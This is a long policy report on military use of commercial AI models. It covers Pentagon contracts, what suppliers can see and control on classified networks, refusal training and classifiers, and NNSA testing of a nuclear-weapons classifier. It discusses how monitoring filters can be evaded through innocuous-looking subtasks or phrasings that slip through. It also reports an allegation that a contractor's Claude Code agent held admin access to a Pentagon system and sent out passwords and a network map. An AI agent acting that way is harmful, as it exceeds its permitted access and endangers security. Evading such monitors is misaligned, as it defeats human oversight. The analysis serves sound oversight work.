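| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data | Surveillance that is not intentional |
| Defense intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | Must comply with surveillance laws and have a defined foreign intelligence purpose | The department affirmed that they will not use the service | A new agreement could admit them |

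The weapons clause adds little to what the department already requires of itself. It applies only where some rule requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment but not approval of each attack. If the department fielded a weapon that chose its own targets and had passed senior review, the clause would not obviously stop OpenAI's model from directing it. OpenAI relies instead on running its models only in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. That may be true of a drone whose radio link the enemy is jamming, but it is less convincing for a weapon with a good connection or for software that picks the targets before launch.

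The March addition improves the surveillance terms. The February text protected "private information", and the department could have argued that data on sale to anyone is not private. The new wording covers data the government buys. The law's largest gap concerns such purchases, and Anthropic had complained about it.

The addition bans only "intentional" domestic surveillance, and in intelligence work that word excludes a great deal. When the NSA targets a foreigner abroad, it also collects the messages of Americans who write to that person. The agencies call this incidental collection, and they may later search those messages. An analyst who asked a model to find patterns in a large foreign dataset might learn much about the Americans in it without, on a narrow reading, intending to watch them. The addition also prohibits "deliberate" tracking, which raises the same question. In a dispute,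 OpenAI would have to prove what officials intended, with most of the evidence classified.

OpenAI also maintains that its contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it signed, so the department could not loosen the limits by changing the rules. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence about testing cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by date, but the clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date, and a court might well read that as whatever policy is currently in force. The surveillance clauses refer to "applicable" law and directives, which sounds more like current rules than those in force at signing. Other parts of the contract may settle the matter, but OpenAI has published only extracts.

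OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that riskier than it was in February. A supplier that withdrew a model from classified networks over a disagreement about surveillance would be denying the government access to it, and there is now a precedent for applying § 4713 regardless of motive.

OpenAI says its other protections are the safety filters it runs itself and staff with security clearances who oversee the work. The value of both depends on how much a company can see on a classified network. In an internal memo that leaked on 4 March, Amodei dismissed the filters as "safety theater", though as a competitor he had reason to criticize them. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

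### Elected officials, engineers or Congress

The department's position rests on democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and both answer for what the armed forces do, whereas nobody elected Amodei. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates a risk in combat even when the supplier means no harm. The institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

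The argument gets stronger as the number of suppliers grows. The department announced classified-network agreements with eight companies in May. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, an officer planning an operation would have to know which model was allowed to help with each step, and a company might revise its list before the operation began. Some limits would also depend on disputed terms. A ship's defenses may have to fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can react, and the captain should not need to wonder whether that counts as autonomous warfare under a software license.

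None of this shows that the department needed to designate Anthropic a security risk. It could have stopped buying Claude, as Lin pointed out, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. Government lawyers gave Lin a better defense of the designation. They argued that Claude was also in contractors' products, so ending the department's own contract would not have removed it. She answered that Michael's memo had never mentioned this argument and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

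Anthropic defends the weapons limit on engineering grounds. The company knows where its model fails and says the model is not ready to choose targets. An aircraft manufacturer that tells the Air Force not to exceed a certain speed is not claiming a veto over operations. An official might reply that the Air Force can test the aircraft itself and may decide to exceed the limit in an emergency, while Anthropic wanted a contractual ban. Directive 3000.09 already requires such testing for autonomous weapons. The better the department's tests are, the less it needs the company's warning, but Hegseth has halved the office that would check those tests independently.

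The reliability argument will also weaken over time. Amodei's February statement referred to what "today's technology" can safely do, and models have improved a good deal since then. If a later Claude picked targets more accurately than soldiers do, Anthropic would have to drop the limit or find another reason for it.

The surveillance limit does not depend on reliability, because a model that tracked every American perfectly would be worse than one that made mistakes. Anthropic's objection is mainly that Congress has not passed a law it should have. Many people agree. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported the company in the D.C. Circuit, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists briefs from former service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI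 and Google acting on their own behalf. But engineers have no special authority on how much privacy Americans should give up for security, so the department's complaint about unelected executives is most persuasive on that question.

A usage policy is also weak protection for the public when the department can buy from someone else. OpenAI had a deal with the department the day after Anthropic refused. Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of mass surveillance but could not prevent surveillance with another company's model.

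Congress could settle the question with a statute, which would bind both the department and every supplier. A statute would also address the objection about accountability, because elected members would have written it. Amodei has called for regulation covering all American frontier AI companies, according to CNA, while the administration has preferred policies that favor growth.

Congress has so far mostly asked for information. It requires notice of changes to Directive 3000.09 and yearly reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the department's large AI suppliers. Such reports would help members of Congress see when a model had failed, but would not by themselves limit how the department uses the models.

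On surveillance, lawmakers have already drafted much of what Anthropic asked for. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. It was not about AI, which may be an advantage, because its limits would apply whichever model an agency used and whatever its contract allowed.

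A law on autonomous weapons would be harder to write. A flat ban on machines that fire without human approval would cover the Navy's Phalanx gun, which has been able to shoot down incoming missiles automatically since 1980 and which few people want to ban. Congress could adopt the directive's exception for supervised defensive systems and write the requirement for senior review into statute. That would let the department keep Phalanx while preventing a future secretary from abolishing the review with a memo.

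## What a company can see and control on classified networks

A limit on military use, whether Congress or a company writes it, works only if someone notices when a user crosses it. With ordinary customers, the company often notices, because its software can check what they send in real time. On a classified network, the company may see nothing. Its remaining control depends on who runs the computers that hold the model and the safeguards around it.

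### From the company to the network

AI companies generally rely on others to put their models on classified networks. Claude got there through a 2024 deal with Palantir, which ran the secure software, and Amazon Web Services, which ran the cloud that held the model (Fortune, 2026). In March 2026, OpenAI similarly agreed to sell its models to defense agencies through Amazon's cloud for classified and unclassified work, according to Reuters.

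The details of Claude's case are public because Anthropic had to show in court what it could not do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the process in August:

1. Anthropic trains a model and provides it to the department or to a main contractor.
2. Cloud providers and the department test its security and evaluate its answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not supervise.
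3. The department approves the model for operational use.
4. The model then stays as delivered. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.
5. To change the model, Anthropic must train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit. If an officer had violated the policy, the company would probably have learned of it from press reports, if at all.

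Anthropic kept some influence over the next model, which it could withhold or train differently. Because models go out of date within months, that influence could matter over a year or two. It would not help with misuse already under way, and the D.C. Circuit has since held that training restrictions into Claude can count as manipulating the product.

### Cloud models and copies in the field

A cloud model runs in a data center, and users reach it over a network. Because every request passes through one place, the operator can log requests, run filters, replace the model for all users at once or cut off an account. A copy on equipment in the field, such as a vehicle or drone, can work without a connection, which is much of its appeal to the military. Any logs stay on the device until someone collects them, and an update takes effect when someone installs it.

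Whoever holds a field copy also has the model's weights and can modify the model. An Anthropic official said in 2025 that the company does not share its weights, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. OpenAI's cloud-only agreement also rules out copies in the field.

| What the company can do | Claude Gov in a classified cloud | OpenAI's classified service, by its own account | A copy on field equipment |
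|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Only by supplying a new model for testing | Updates its own filters | Only when someone installs a new version |
| Log | The system records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read | No public description of the logs | Logs stay on the device |
| Monitor | No | Through filters and cleared staff | Not while the device is offline |
| Switch off | No | Can end the contract; no mention of a technical switch | Not while the device is offline |

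Cloud hosting does not by itself let a company see how its model is used. Anthropic's Claude Gov ran in a cloud that other organizations operated, so Anthropic had no view of its use. OpenAI runs its own filters, and says it keeps "full discretion" over them and can independently verify that nobody crosses its limits.

If that is accurate, OpenAI has more power over a deployed system than Anthropic had. Emil Michael's memo warned that a supplier might "alter the behavior of the model" during a war. A company that can update its filters at will could more easily do that than one that cannot reach its model. The department may have accepted this because it trusts OpenAI more, or because the unpublished terms restrict when OpenAI can make changes.

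Google gave up more control. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which cited The Information. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, complained publicly that his employer "can't veto usage".

### What refusals can catch

The first of the three controls companies rely on is training a model to decline certain requests. Because the refusals are part of the model, they work even in a copy used in the field without a network connection. Military versions refuse fewer requests. Anthropic advertises in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Jeans and Seetharaman reported that OpenAI removed many of its usual restrictions for the unclassified GenAI.mil but kept some, and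 that Google and xAI had struck similar deals.

There is a good reason to relax models' refusals for military users. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark built on military doctrine, measured how often models declined questions that were legitimate under that doctrine. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never did. DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Llama model refused some about weapons control status, the standing orders that tell air defense crews when they may fire. These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently. But military vocabulary seems to have triggered the refusals, and a model that refuses questions about routine orders is of little use to a soldier. The measure counts only wrongful refusals, so a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score.

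A model can judge a request only by the text it receives. Suppose an analyst asks which buildings near a radar station are likely to be full at ten in the morning. The analyst may want to keep civilians out of a strike or may be choosing what to hit. An ordinary customer might explain the purpose, but an analyst on a secret program may have orders not to, and the model cannot check an explanation. Training can teach a model to refuse plainly wrong requests, but it does much less to prevent an unlawful project made up of ordinary-looking tasks.

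### What filters can catch

Companies also use separate filters, often called classifiers, to score a model's prompts or answers for signs of trouble. The classifiers on commercial Claude can detect some harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited version that records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot read the scores, so they are useful only if someone in the government reads them.

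Filters have two advantages over refusals. A company that operates its own filters can change them without retraining the model, and their records can reveal patterns across many requests. For example, one question about an American's travel means little, but ten thousand in a week suggest that someone is building a surveillance system.

Filters cannot establish whether the work is lawful, because a search covered by a court order may use the same words as an illegal one, and the order itself may be classified. A filter can flag suspicious work, but a person with access to the facts then has to investigate.

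### Engineers and overseers with clearances

OpenAI promises that cleared engineers will help the government use its models and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". Unlike a filter, they can ask an officer what a request is for. The officer does not have to tell them, because a clearance only makes someone eligible to see secrets, and the government still decides who needs to know each one. An employee who learned of a troubling operation could not describe it to colleagues who lacked the right access, possibly including the executives who would decide whether to end the contract.

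The contract documents that The Intercept obtained cover the engineers in more detail than the researchers. An amended OpenAI document dated 27 February provides for company engineers to work inside the military, helping government employees install and use the system. OpenAI can send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region such as the Middle East. They may see more of how officers use the model than anyone else at OpenAI. But their job under the clause is to make the system work, and an engineer who depends on a commander's cooperation is poorly placed to police how the command uses it.

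The same document has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The section might describe what OpenAI's researchers can inspect or cover the government's own checks. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' papers on classified networks, which could include one.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that this close involvement "casts some doubt" on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. It might instead help a company enforce its limits, since its staff would be present. Which is more likely depends on whether the staff can report what they see, and that is unclear from the public text.

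### The wording on "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released papers, an updated contract labeled P00003, called for testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept also obtained a paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, showing that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded P00003.

OpenAI says the released text was a draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the department agreed to remove it. A department spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. The government's lawyer at first confirmed the document but later took the same position. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. The version signed on 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but the text under it is redacted.

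The evidence does not show that OpenAI accepted the phrase "minimal refusal rates", though by the company's own account the department proposed it. Heidy Khlaaf thinks it probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also refer only to wrongful refusals, which are a nuisance, and Anthropic sells Claude Gov partly on having fewer of them. But a contract aimed only at those could have specified few refusals of lawful requests. Without that qualifier, a model could meet the standard by answering everything.

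### The strike in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the American war with Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, including scores of children. US Central Command, which ran the operation, declined to comment on whether AI had played a role, citing the pending investigation.

*Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the command had used Claude during the strikes to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, where it helped generate "points of interest" for staff to examine. These uses were reason to ask whether Claude had anything to do with the school, but they do not show that it did.

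Dario Amodei said in an interview, "We don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*). He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

Those two statements are hard to reconcile. Amodei was probably right that a person approved the strike, since Maven is meant to require human approval. But he had no records of his own, so his confidence must have come from the department's procedures or assurances. Human approval can also be cursory. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warned that AI could speed up targeting until human decisions become a "rubber stamp". Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Planners may have studied many of them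 long before the war, so the rate does not show how much time anyone spent on a given target.

If an officer chose the site, better access would not have given Anthropic grounds to object under its policy. But it could have helped the company learn whether Claude suggested the site and, if so, whether the fault lay in the model or the data. Aircraft makers help investigate crashes for much the same reason. Officials may not want a supplier reading targeting files, but they could give cleared engineers the relevant prompts and answers after a serious error.

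The department had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike by June. That month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until he releases the Minab investigation, according to Amnesty International USA.

### Replacing Claude

Anthropic's complaint noted that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems at the height of the company's dispute with it. Central Command was using Claude against Iran within hours of the president's order to stop using the model. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave every office 180 days to remove it.

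That period ended at the start of September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On that schedule, the whole move took about seven months. Michael said Maven had switched "months ago", but Manson and Chang were still describing Claude as part of it in June. If both accounts are right, Maven, which was used for targeting in a war, took more than three months to change models.

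Seven months is quick by the department's standards, but the department had advantages it might lack in another split with a supplier. OpenAI signed its classified agreement on the day of the split. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the transition required. Anthropic also could not switch off the deployed model, so the department could keep using it during the transition. A supplier that ran its own service and wanted to leave quickly could cause much more trouble.

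Michael, who called the reliance on one model a mistake, also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. He had an interest in saying so, and the comparison may be unfair to Claude. A deployed model does not improve, so if the department took no new versions after February, users were comparing the latest ChatGPT with an older version of Claude.

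### Testing before deployment

According to the court record, officials test each new Claude model by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. But in 2025 the department would not say whether it had vetted the four companies' models before signing the CDAO agreements. An official told DefenseScoop only that the department was "exercising risk management practices".

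Jack Shanahan said the official had been asked an easy question and "swung and missed". He wanted a plain statement that the department would work with the companies on testing. He did not object to people experimenting with the models, but he thought operational use requires confidence based on both the companies' own test results and the government's ability to run tests itself.

Based on published evaluations, Khlaaf doubted that the models would meet the usual thresholds for critical military systems. She also warned that tests may miss flaws that appear only in particular circumstances, and that small errors in office work can build up until they affect intelligence or decisions. Her first point is probably weaker now, since the models of 2025 are several generations old, but the other two would also apply to better models.

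Tests of a model also leave out the people who use it. In June 2026, Shanahan told a Stanford workshop that putting Claude into Maven could dilute human judgment. AI is supposed to give officers more time to think, but he worried that "Type A" personalities would use that time to make more decisions instead of better ones. To find out whether they do, the department would have to test whole teams under realistic pressure, and repeat the tests when a new model changed how they worked.

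### A personal agent on a Pentagon network

Safeguards on approved models don't cover tools that staff bring in themselves. Shanahan said in 2025 that Pentagon staff were already using commercial models without permission. One motive is to save time. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could match four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox.

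WIRED reported a more serious case in October 2026, summarized in IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). A contractor for the consulting firm Accenture allegedly connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a system used by several intelligence agencies. The system held sensitive material and was on NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network. The agent reportedly had administrative access for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

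Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. It did not name the investigators or say whether it denies the connection took place. The department declined to comment on the systems. The reporting does not show that anyone stole classified information or reached the department's classified networks, which are physically separate from the internet.

If the report is accurate, Anthropic had better technical means of noticing this agent than anything Claude did in Maven, because its commercial products have real-time monitoring. When WIRED asked about the case, the company pointed to its usage policy, which forbids bypassing security controls without permission.

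## Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge

An AI company that monitors its products for nuclear weapons risks has to know what to look for, but much of that knowledge is secret and held by people at the NNSA and the weapons laboratories. Those people do not run Claude or ChatGPT and cannot see what the public asks these models. In 2024 the NNSA and Anthropic began working on the problem together, and by August 2025 they had built a filter that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

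### What the law keeps secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

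The best-known test of this rule came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge barred publication, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material. No higher court has decided whether the First Amendment lets the government suppress a private citizen's own deductions, or those of a chatbot.

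The rule seems to make an accurate weapon design Restricted Data even if a model produced it, which makes ordinary testing difficult. To test a model on most subjects, a company writes questions and correct answers, then compares the model's answers with its own. For warhead design, it cannot lawfully keep the correct answers on its ordinary systems, and nearly all of its staff lack the clearance to read them. Without those answers, testers cannot tell whether a model would help a bomb maker or is giving plausible but wrong information.

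OpenAI ran into this limit with o1, released in December 2024. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer and security fellow at MIT, wrote the test questions, and OpenAI reported that the finished model scored 70 percent on one set. The company concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. But it said that it had used no classified information, could not assess certain steps in making a weapon, and would need the Energy Department for a full test. The score is therefore hard to interpret, because the most important steps may be ones that only people in the government could ask about.

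### How the NNSA and Anthropic built the filter

The NNSA began by red-teaming Anthropic's models, which meant trying to get them to give answers that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It tested Claude 3 Sonnet first and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic dates the formal partnership to February 2024, while Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) gives April as the start of testing. The months in between probably went into setup. The tests ran in a Top Secret Amazon Web Services cloud environment that the Energy Department already had, so NNSA staff could use secret knowledge in their questions and judge the answers against it.

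Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report from February 2026, says that the NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" from its tests and that Anthropic does not publish the results. The company does not run its own tests of its models' nuclear knowledge. It judged that Opus 4.6 fell below its higher danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the trials it described to support that judgment were about biology. Anthropic also acknowledged that restrictions on information limit its understanding of who might misuse a model and what they would need from it.

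After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. The method depends on this step, which is possible because an indicator can reveal much less than the information it helps protect. The NNSA presumably had to leave out any indicator that would itself reveal a secret, so the filter may miss a question that looks innocent to everyone who does not know the secret.

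Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, the two sides needed example conversations, but the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its customers' chats, so they used artificial ones. Anthropic generated more than 300, some harmful and some harmless, from sample prompts that the NNSA supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

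The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. It labeled the other 5.2 percent of harmful prompts harmless, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted when Anthropic announced the tool on 21 August. These preliminary figures probably overstate how well the classifier works in real use. Axios reported that Anthropic used artificial prompts for both training and testing, and Anthropic found that they were clearer examples than real conversations.

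The classifier's results were less clear-cut when Anthropic ran it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know the classifier was running.

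Anthropic gives no counts from real use, so outsiders cannot tell how many conversations the classifier flagged or how many were genuine attempts to get help with a weapon. The NNSA would have trouble checking because it does not see customers' chats. Anthropic's reviewers do, but they have to decide whether a flagged chat is harmless without knowing nuclear secrets.

### What zero false alarms can prove

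A test with no false alarms sounds perfect, but its value depends on how many harmless prompts it included. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *p* of harmless conversations. The chance that it gets through *n* harmless test prompts without a single false alarm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the test leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

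(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The published percentages allow an estimate of *n*, the number of harmless prompts. All of the classifier's errors were harmful prompts that it missed, which made up 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts. Harmful prompts were therefore about 73 percent of the total (3.8 divided by 5.2). The other 27 percent were harmless, which is about 85 prompts if the total was a little over 300.

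Three divided by 85 is 3.5 percent, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless nuclear conversation in 28 could still have raised no false alarms in Anthropic's test. At that rate, it would raise about 35,000 false alarms in a million such conversations. Even if all 300 prompts had been harmless, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 1 percent, or 10,000 per million conversations.

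The 35,000 figure is an upper limit, and the real number could be a few dozen. It also applies only to conversations on nuclear subjects like those in the test, since the classifier would presumably flag conversations about recipes or spreadsheets far less often. However, the formula assumes that real conversations resemble the test prompts, and the Middle East episode showed that some do not. Anthropic would need about 300,000 harmless test conversations without a false alarm to show by this method that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000.

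False alarms matter because real attempts are rare. If ten of the million conversations came from people trying to build a weapon, the classifier would catch nine or ten, but reviewers might have to find those among 35,000 false alarms. A filter with that much uncertainty is better suited to selecting conversations for closer review than to blocking users automatically.

The 5.2 percent that the filter missed is more worrying if a certain phrasing reliably gets through. If the misses are random, someone developing a weapon would probably trip the filter at some point, because they would have to ask many questions.

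### Other companies and other tests

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, so that any developer could build a similar filter with the NNSA. A rival could copy the engineering fairly cheaply, but it is not required to, and it would need its own arrangement with the agency to check the labels.

Most testing of other companies' models goes through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. Since November 2024 it has convened the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which includes experts from the Energy and Defense Departments. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions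 with reduced or missing safeguards so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide.

The agreements allow testing in classified settings, which serious testing for nuclear weapons knowledge would need. But Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes CAISI's core work as testing for cybersecurity, biological, and chemical risks. The taskforce could bring in nuclear testers and may have done so, though CAISI's announcement doesn't mention testing for nuclear knowledge.

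President Trump added a second program on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

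Officials finalized the framework by early August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Five weeks later, the White House had still not released it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

| Arrangement | Companies | Dangers tested | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA partnership, from 2024 | Anthropic | Nuclear and radiological | The classifier's test scores, but not the results of red-teaming the models |
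| CAISI agreements, renewed in 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | The number of evaluations; publication of assessments stopped in June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Any developer that volunteers | Cyber | The order, but not the framework as of September 2026 |

The executive order covers only cyber capabilities and does not name the Energy Department among the agencies responsible. As far as public documents show, a company could take part in both of the broader programs without anyone checking what information its model can give about warheads. Adding nuclear weapons to the order would take little drafting, since the NNSA already has a tested procedure. Staffing the tests would be harder, because cleared weapons experts who have other jobs would have to spend time on each new model.

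The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticizes the order because the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard while cleared agencies keep the final decision.

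The NNSA has a similar double role in its work with Anthropic, because it both wrote the list of indicators and checked the labels. The proposed remedy is less suitable there, since the research centers that know most about warhead design are the NNSA's own laboratories. JASON might be a better choice, as its cleared scientists have reviewed the laboratories' work before.

### The weapons laboratories as customers

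The laboratories that could test these models are also using them. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at Livermore and Sandia. The announced uses included work on securing nuclear materials, and OpenAI promised that researchers with clearances would review such uses case by case. That July Livermore expanded its use of Claude to much of its staff, and Anthropic presented the arrangement as a blueprint for other national laboratories. Anthropic has also joined the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which is meant to bring frontier AI to all 17 of the department's laboratories.

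The computing needed for more sensitive work is becoming available. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set up a cloud for Secret Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services. If the agency puts commercial models there, its scientists could use them directly on weapons data. The NNSA would then have to make sure that none of that data reached the supplier, because a public model trained on warhead data would be much more dangerous than the ones it has been testing.

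Wider use should make the laboratories better testers, since scientists who work with a model every day learn where it goes wrong. But a laboratory that depends on a model for its research also has some reason not to find it dangerous. This conflict of interest is milder than the companies' own, because the laboratories buy the models rather than sell them, but it still weakens the argument that research centers make neutral judges.

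This kind of cooperation can also stop for reasons unrelated to bomb making. In February 2026, after the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered all federal agencies, including the NNSA, to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within a week, Salem (2026) pointed to possible consequences for the NNSA in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. Anthropic can keep running a filter it has already built, but without the agency it cannot get an updated list of indicators or have a new model tested against classified knowledge.

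### Is the danger large enough?

Some critics doubt that a chatbot adds much to the danger. A WIRED article excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* calls building nuclear weapons a "solved problem", says the basic science is 80 years old, and notes that North Korea built its bombs without a chatbot.

In 1964 Livermore hired young physicists with no weapons experience to see whether they could design a bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a plutonium design that the laboratory considered credible. A country or group with capable physicists could therefore find a workable design long before AI. Getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium would be much harder, because it takes large industrial plants or theft. OpenAI appears to rate the nuclear risk from AI lower than Anthropic does. In April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of risks it formally tracks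 to a list for further research.

The Livermore experiment also offers some support for the filter. The physicists had doctorates and spent more than two years on the design. A model that let less qualified people do the same work in a few weeks would widen the group that could attempt it. It might also help with the machining, chemistry and troubleshooting that a paper design leaves out, and with the engineering needed to enrich uranium. It is far from certain that current models can do any of this, and the people best placed to find out cannot publish their answer. Since the filter costs little to run, even a small chance of stopping a serious attempt probably justifies it, provided false alarms do not get innocent users into trouble.

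Anthropic's classifier works because conversations with Claude pass through Anthropic's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately without a filter, and retrain it to remove its refusals. A government program with money for centrifuges can afford to do this. The classifier therefore protects only against misuse of Claude, and that protection is most useful when Claude is clearly more capable than the models anyone can download.

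Officials could test open-weight models, as CAISI has done with DeepSeek's, to judge how much risk they pose, but they cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A developer could instead remove weapons-related documents from the training data, and copies of the model would keep that protection. Someone would still have to identify the documents, so a list like the NNSA's could be useful to open-weight developers too. The NNSA would have to be willing to share it with them, and many of the best-known open-weight developers are Chinese.

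Companies also stand to gain a reputation for responsibility with little effort. Anthropic built a fairly ordinary filter, tested it on a few hundred prompts, and could then describe itself as the partner of the agency that makes American warheads. The announcement came five weeks after its award from the CDAO, when AI companies were competing for government customers with deep discounts. Outsiders cannot check the most important results, the NNSA's findings about the models themselves.

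In Anthropic's favor, it published the miss rate and described the false alarms over Middle East news, which a company interested only in publicity might have left out. Agency staff also spent a year red-teaming before there was anything to announce. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk about six months later, so if the company hoped the partnership would gain it official goodwill, it gained very little.

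The NNSA could make the credit easier to judge by publishing how many models it has tested, from how many companies, and whether the safeguards it recommended worked when it tested again. It would have to withhold which model gave the most dangerous answers, since a bomb maker could use that to choose a model, but the other information would reveal nothing about how to build a weapon.

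## AI in nuclear warning, command and control

The NNSA tests AI models because they might help someone build a nuclear weapon. The Defense Department faces a separate decision about how much AI to allow in the command, control and communications (NC3) systems for the nuclear weapons the United States already has. US policy prohibits letting a model order a launch, but it leaves open much of how AI may be used before the president decides, when a mistake could also start a war.

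### From a launch to an order

A missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine off the coast could arrive in half that time. In those minutes, the people and machines of NC3 have to complete five steps:

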